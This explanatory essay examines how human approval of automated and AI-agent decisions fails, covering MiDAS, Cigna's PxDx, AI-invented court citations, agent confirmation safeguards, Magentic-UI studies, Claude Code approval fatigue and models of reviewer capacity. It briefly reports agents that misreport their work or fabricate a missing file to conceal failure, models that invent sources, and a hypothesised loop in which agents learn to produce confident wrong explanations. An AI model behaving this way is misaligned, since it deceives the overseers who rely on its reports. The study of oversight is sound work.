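The final count is a better figure than the 93 percent that news reports often quote alone, because it covers far more cases. The journalist Robert Charette, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, split that count by who had made the decision. The computer alone made 40,195 findings, of which 85 percent were wrong. Employees had some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. The difference doesn't measure how much the employees helped, since they may have handled different kinds of case. Still, about 9,900 people were wrongly accused after an employee had been involved.

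An overturned finding also doesn't prove innocence. In 72 percent of the reversals counted by May 2017, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Someone who earned 6,000 dollars in six weeks and then lost her job would seem to have earned about 460 dollars in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven for which she claimed benefits. The reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't. Some of the 44,000 people may therefore have claimed money they weren't owed, but the state lacked adequate evidence when it accused them.

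An earlier warning came in February 2016, when the state auditor reported that only 8 percent of the fraud findings had been upheld on appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are not a random sample, and the error rate among them was higher than the 70 percent among people who did not appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time, which weakened the only check that used what claimants knew.

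The agency could stop the system and did so in August 2015, when it handed fraud decisions to trained staff. People MiDAS had already accused waited longer for a remedy. In December 2016, Sander Levin, a member of Congress, was still calling for a review of all the automatic findings, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses software called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor signs the denials. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Cigna's doctors were signing them without opening patients' files. The doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit that draws on this reporting. That is about 100 hours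 in total, whereas spending five minutes on each request would have taken about 25,000 hours.

The plaintiffs allege that doctors approved denials in batches, according to Healthcare Dive. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once after a minute's pause produces the same average of just over a second per claim without having looked at any of them.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. In court, it has argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

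The plaintiffs filed the fourth version of their complaint in June 2024, and Cigna responded that this version still contained no evidence of improper denials. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. A patient in Connecticut had earlier withdrawn a nearly identical suit.

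Even if the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it doesn't establish how many denials were wrong. If the software applied the right rule correctly, the doctors could sign almost instantly and still nearly always be right. ProPublica describes only one test beforehand, a legal one. A former official recalled that the team had worried about a "legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved the idea. Appeals would not reveal the error rate either. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal a denial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. That would be about 600 appeals for 300,000 denials, and the people who appealed might differ from the rest as much as Michigan's appellants did.

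### Invented sources in signed documents

Language models create a different problem for approvers, because they can invent sources that look real. In the summer of 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders for this reason. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, explained in a letter that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. His rules forbade this, but he had only given them orally. He didn't know anyone was using the tool, so he couldn't have had it tested.

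Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. In *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, Arrington (2026) reported that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and cited statements by four people who may not exist.

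Both judges wrote that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, and that an early draft had reached the public record without that review. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both had signed the rulings. Neither said in his letter whether he had read the text before signing it, or for how long.

Lawyers found the errors after two days in the Mississippi case and 22 days in the New Jersey case. They knew who the parties were and had a strong reason to read closely.

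Wingate's court then issued a corrected order, which still cited a case that doesn't exist. So even people who knew that the first draft contained inventions failed to remove them all. A local news site, Mississippi Today, had publicly questioned the citation of the nonexistent case in July 2025, according to Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026). In October 2026 an appeals court overturned Wingate's later order against the law and gave the case to another judge. In a similar case in 2026, a Louisiana lawyer's clerk noticed invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

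The appeals court rejected Wingate's description of his errors as "clerical", by which he meant that they did not affect his core reasoning. He had deleted the false evidence without explaining why his order should stand without it, according to the court's ruling as quoted in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). His defence is a common one for documents with invented sources, and it is sometimes right, since a decision can be correct even if a citation is not. A benefits agency could also have to show that its decision stands without the false evidence if it correctly refused a claim but its letter cited an unanswered request that it had never sent.

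The consulting firm Deloitte made a similar defence in Australia. The employment department had paid it about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist, including a book attributed to a colleague of his. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. Deloitte replaced the report, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and repaid part of the fee, but the recommendations did not change.

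Such cases continued in 2026, some involving lawyers for public bodies. In July a federal judge in Michigan could not find a decision that a government lawyer had cited in an immigration case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the page reference led to an opinion about commercial arbitration. The judge thought AI had probably invented the case but imposed no penalty. In a dispute over legal fees in Aberdeen, Mississippi, lawyers on both sides, including the city's, submitted invented citations. Two of the four lawyers had signed without reading, and the judge called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp", according to Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026). Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma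 state judge admitted that an order he drafted with research from ChatGPT contained two invented citations.

In each of these cases, somebody asked a chatbot or search tool for text and then filed it. There seems to be no published inquiry yet into an official who signed a decision that an agent had prepared by querying records itself. Errors in such decisions may take longer to surface, because only the agency can see whose wages its agent looked up, whereas anyone with a law library can discover that a cited case doesn't exist.

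### Checks that would have found the errors

None of these errors needed a sophisticated test.

| Failure | Check that would have exposed it | Why it did not happen in time |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Compare a sample of debts with payslips; follow the legal advice | The scheme left proof to recipients, and the government went ahead despite the advice |
| MiDAS | Ask employers for weekly wages in a sample of cases | The system issued findings without waiting for a person |
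| Cigna, if the allegations are true | Open the patient's file for a sample of denials | Doctors signed in batches |
| Court orders | Look up every party, quotation and case | Staff published a draft that had skipped review |
| Deloitte report | Look up every reference | Neither the firm nor the department caught the false ones before publication |

A very small sample could have been enough to test MiDAS. If 70 percent of its findings were wrong, ten chosen at random would have had a 99.8 percent chance of including at least three wrong ones. An afternoon of checking might have been enough to stop the launch and spare Michigan the 62,000 reviews it needed to correct the errors.

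Requiring an officer to approve each debt would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt's errors, though one lawyer took the commission's key message to be that there "should have been a human in the loop", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An officer who saw only a person's yearly income and reported earnings would have found that the income had been divided correctly and approved the debt. To catch the error, she would have needed the payslips and the authority to refuse. Even then, she could have corrected only one debt at a time, and no officer had the power to abolish the method.

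Looking up citations is easier to organise. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printed copy of each cited case. The attachments also let the judge see whether anyone did the check, which a signature does not. The benefits agency could do the same by attaching the register entry to each draft. A general instruction is weaker, such as the federal judiciary's recommendation on 31 July 2025, after both faulty orders, that users independently verify everything AI produces (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Both judges already had a review procedure, but staff could publish a draft that had not been through it. A case system that blocked a document until someone had recorded each check would have made that harder.

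Keeping the original matters too. Wingate removed the first order from public view, and the appeals judges wrote that they were "lucky" the state's lawyers had filed a copy as an exhibit.

### Selection among reported failures

Inquiries can establish how a safeguard failed, and sometimes on which day, but they can't show how often safeguards fail. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain material invented by AI, 1,116 of them from the United States. The Straits Times notes that this crowd-sourced list is not definitive. Nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and judges have prepared with AI, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The American figure may reflect more use of AI, more lawsuits or more people reporting cases. US federal courts don't systematically track such incidents nationally.

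Some errors are also much more likely than others to lead to an inquiry. Suppose two agencies each send out 5,000 wrong decisions a year. In one, every error comes from the same averaging rule, so a lawyer who wins one case can point to thousands like it. In the other, the errors have hundreds of unrelated causes, and each looks like an isolated slip. The first agency will probably face an inquiry, while the second may never learn of most of its errors. Known failures therefore tend to involve errors with a common cause, or errors that outsiders can check, such as false citations.

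Every inquiry into a failed approval starts from an error that got through, so a catch rate calculated from inquiries would be zero even if officers caught 99 percent of errors. When an officer notices that the wages belong to another woman and corrects the draft, the claimant gets the right decision and nobody investigates.

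## Approving an agent's actions while it works

An officer who reviews a finished draft makes one decision per claim. If the agent instead asks for permission as it works, she may have to decide at every step whether to let it query a register, accept a document or save a letter. At six requests per claim, the agent would make 600,000 requests a year on the invented agency's 100,000 claims. The agency's five officers, who had just under five minutes for each draft, would have 48 seconds for each request.

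Each request also shows the officer only part of the case. She may approve opening a register entry, which is harmless in itself, without knowing that the agent will copy another woman's wages from it three steps later. She may approve saving a draft as routine without knowing that this also closes the claimant's file. To judge such steps, she has to remember what the agent has done and foresee what it will do next. Mitchell and colleagues say that current interfaces are not designed to support this.

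The officer often has to rely on the agent's account of its work, and that account can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant had an agent order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find.

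### When an agent has to stop and ask

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser to buy things and manage email for its user. Before the release, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

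OpenAI added three safeguards to Operator. The agent asked for confirmation before finalising an action with outside effects, such as a purchase. On sensitive sites, such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode can show that somebody has the page open, but not that they are reading it. Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transactions.

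OpenAI measured how often its agents asked for approval when they should have. It tested the first version of Operator on 607 tasks and later repeated the test on a version built on its o3 model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares both versions with a newer agent on a later test.

| Test | First Operator | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should, first test | 92% | 94% | No figure |
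| Asks for confirmation when it should, later test | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0 percent an underestimate because of limitations in the test. For the most serious actions, ChatGPT agent asked for approval every time before completing a payment or changing access permissions, and 99.9 percent of the time before sending a high-stakes message. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases with these percentages, so readers can't calculate how high the true failure rate might be. In discussing a different kind of test, for alignment, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

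When an agent asks for approval, its user still has to notice the mistake. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator asked for confirmation on a similar share of risky actions, so OpenAI probably assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked about. If an agent asks about 92 percent of its wrong actions and officers catch 40 percent of those, they stop only 37 percent of the wrong actions. The test results in the table also don't count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent on confirmation.

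Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers two forms of approval. With "user confirmation", the agent pauses before it runs a function, and the user sees the function's name and the values it will use, then answers yes or no. With "return of control", the agent hands the proposed action to the customer's own software, which can show it to a person, check it, change the values or reject it. AWS demonstrates both with an agent that helps employees request time off. In *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, AWS recommends confirmation as protection against hidden instructions in material the agent reads.

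Return of control would probably suit the benefits agency better, because the case system could compare the claimant's date of birth with the one in the wage register before anyone saw the draft. An officer who saw only a function name and a claim number would have no reason to suspect that the wages belonged to someone else.

Users can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising a browsing agent, lets users edit the plan, take over the browser while the agent works, and approve irreversible actions. A plan is short, and correcting it early can prevent a series of mistakes. But an agent can carry out a good plan badly. For example, the plan may correctly include "Look up the claimant's wages", but the agent may then open the wrong person's entry. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable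 guide to what it would do.

### Tests of people who check a browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once and could watch the browser, read the agent's steps and intervene. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza still went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes.

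The aquarium task resembles a benefits calculation in that a wrong input can produce a plausible total. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Some participants had doubts but didn't check. One saw that the agent was not on the official website and trusted it anyway.

In the second study, the team replaced the long list of steps with three kinds of summary but kept the full list available. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answer was correct.

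| Summary | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when it was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart drew participants' attention to the agent's process, and they often accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. The checklist listed what had to be true and what the agent had assumed. But each summary was used with a different set of three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

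The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary interface and four with a new one, and the team balanced the tasks and their order. Half the answers were wrong. The new interface combined the checklist with the full list of steps and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants could also search the web or do the task themselves, and had about five minutes per answer.

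Accuracy rose from 72.9 percent with the ordinary interface (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1 percent with the other (37 of 48). The published averages imply that this was because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary interface and none with the other. They recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers, about 54 percent, with either interface, although with so few judgements the true rate of catching wrong answers could easily be 35 or 70 percent.

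Participants who recognised an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one, but this difference could be due to chance. More worryingly, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. With the new interface, they were also more confident than people who correctly rejected a wrong answer, who averaged 4.2. A benefits agency would therefore learn little about which approvals to recheck by asking officers how sure they were.

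The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as sums, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. An officer has the same difficulty when a draft lists only one of a claimant's two employers.

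These studies were small, and the participants knew their job was to find errors. Several participants said they wouldn't put in as much effort in everyday life, so people who use an agent at work may catch fewer than half of its errors.

### What records of approvals show

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. It describes people no longer paying close attention to what they approve as "approval fatigue". By August the share was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

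Approving 97 percent of commands would be reasonable if 97 percent were harmless and useful. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything automatically. People may object to plans more often because they have preferences about how to do the work, while most single commands are routine. The comparison doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more dangerous actions than reviewing commands.

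The 97 percent approval rate also covers only the requests that users still receive. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If users mostly turned off requests they would always approve, the remaining requests should be more questionable than average, which makes the high approval rate a little more worrying.

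Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but intervene more often. jc-aiwiki, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that automatic approval rose from 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

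None of these records shows how many dangerous actions users caught. To measure that, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command.

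Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, an even lower rate than for the other commands. Having people review every command after the automatic check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

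Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely cause of the drop, but testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. They worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than professionals at work. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was making auto mode the default.

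Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These records are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

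### How more requests could reduce safety

If people review less carefully as requests accumulate, an agent that asks more often may let more harm through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan explores this possibility by sending those of his 125 coding-agent actions that score above a risk threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests have already come in:

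reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th.

Lowering the threshold for requesting approval sends more dangerous actions to the reviewer, but also more harmless ones, which use up the reviewer's attention. Turan tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the agent never asked or because the reviewer missed them.

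| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose an officer at the benefits agency behaves like the reviewer with a capacity of 25 and receives 100 requests, ten of them for wrong actions spread evenly through the day. The officer catches 5.6 of the ten on average. If the agency instead sends only the 50 most doubtful requests, and these include eight of the ten wrong actions, the officer catches about seven. But if the risk scores are no better than chance, the 50 requests contain only five wrong actions, and the officer catches about 4.4, fewer than if the agency had sent all 100. Whether sending fewer requests helps therefore depends on how well the agency sorts them as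 well as on the officer's fatigue.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the main result follows from that assumption. To see whether others would agree with his own labels for the actions, he had a language model label them as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers.

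The experiment with paid testers gives some support to the idea that reviewers catch less as they tire, but not to Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. The testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session. If the benefits agency's officers were similar, they would miss about 83 percent of dangerous actions even without fatigue.

Turan limits the argument to subjective judgements whose outcomes become known late. Where a correct answer exists, as in a fraud case that investigators can eventually settle, he would compare the person's and the machine's answers with it and use whichever is more accurate. Deciding whether an income falls below a limit is closer to the fraud case than deciding whether a command is too risky to run.

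### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues think that overseers suffer more than short-term fatigue, and that long use of agents wears down their skills ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial operators, and the fall in unaided detection among colonoscopy doctors may be an example of this loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents give people fewer occasions to look for evidence and consider alternatives.

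The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Suppose a tired officer accepts a fluent but wrong explanation, and the developer counts the approval as a success when training the next model. The next agent may then produce more confident, easily skimmed explanations, which officers will scrutinise even less. The loop requires no intention to deceive anyone. It remains a hypothesis, as the paper reports no experiment that tests it.

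Their remedies fall into six groups, which apply to the benefits agency as follows.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Before stopping a payment, the officer writes down what evidence would change the decision |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent may read records freely but needs approval to change one |
| Monitoring of reviewers | A supervisor is alerted when officers stop opening the wage register |
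| Training | Officers regularly decide claims without the agent |
| Workload | Officers take breaks and rotate between reviewing drafts and deciding claims |
| Role design | Nobody whose bonus depends on fast approvals reviews drafts |

Some of these could conflict. Extra questions take attention, so adding friction at every step could cause the fatigue it is meant to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues would add friction only to consequential decisions. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy whatever is measured. If officers know that the agency counts register look-ups, they may open the entry without reading it.

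One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent at a higher rate, which is some evidence of adaptation but doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

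Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary but think organisations also have to change workloads and incentives. In the controlled test, the new Magentic-UI interface made people more confident without helping them recognise more wrong answers, which supports their caution.

A third objection is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that some failures are unavoidable because users want different and sometimes conflicting things. They add that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if those people have stopped judging carefully.

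### A person at every step, or narrower permissions

American officials disagreed about whether to keep a human in the loop at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called doing so "untenable" because, after cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (FedScoop, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026). He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who does it remains responsible for the consequences.

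Rojas was talking mainly about cost and Phogat about responsibility, so both could be right. An agency may be responsible for an agent that it can't afford to supervise at each step, and might then have to use it for fewer tasks. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, doubted that the government has enough oversight or ability to understand what the technology is doing. His concern applies to Rojas's monitoring as much as to Phogat's reviewers.

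Narrow permissions prevent some errors without requiring anyone to notice them. Rojas would not give an agent his own access rights. At the benefits agency, an agent that worked through an officer's account could do anything the officer could, including stopping a payment. With its own account, limited to reading records and saving drafts, it could not stop a payment directly. The agency would also have to make sure saving a draft did not close a file. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended putting such controls outside the agent.

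Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include both approaches in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with an accompanying report on agents. Its ten principles for managing agents include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the ten are much better established in practice than others.

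Permissions can't stop the agent from using the wrong woman's wages. The agent must be able to read the wage register and write a draft to do its job, and that access is enough to make the mistake. A person or an automated check still has to compare the two dates of birth.

Making actions reversible helps only if somebody discovers the error. The agency could wait two weeks before stopping any payment and tell the claimant in advance. The claimant, who knows her own earnings, would then have time to object, and the officer could reverse the decision with one click. The delay would help a new claimant less if the agency wrongly refused her, because she has no payment to keep while she waits.
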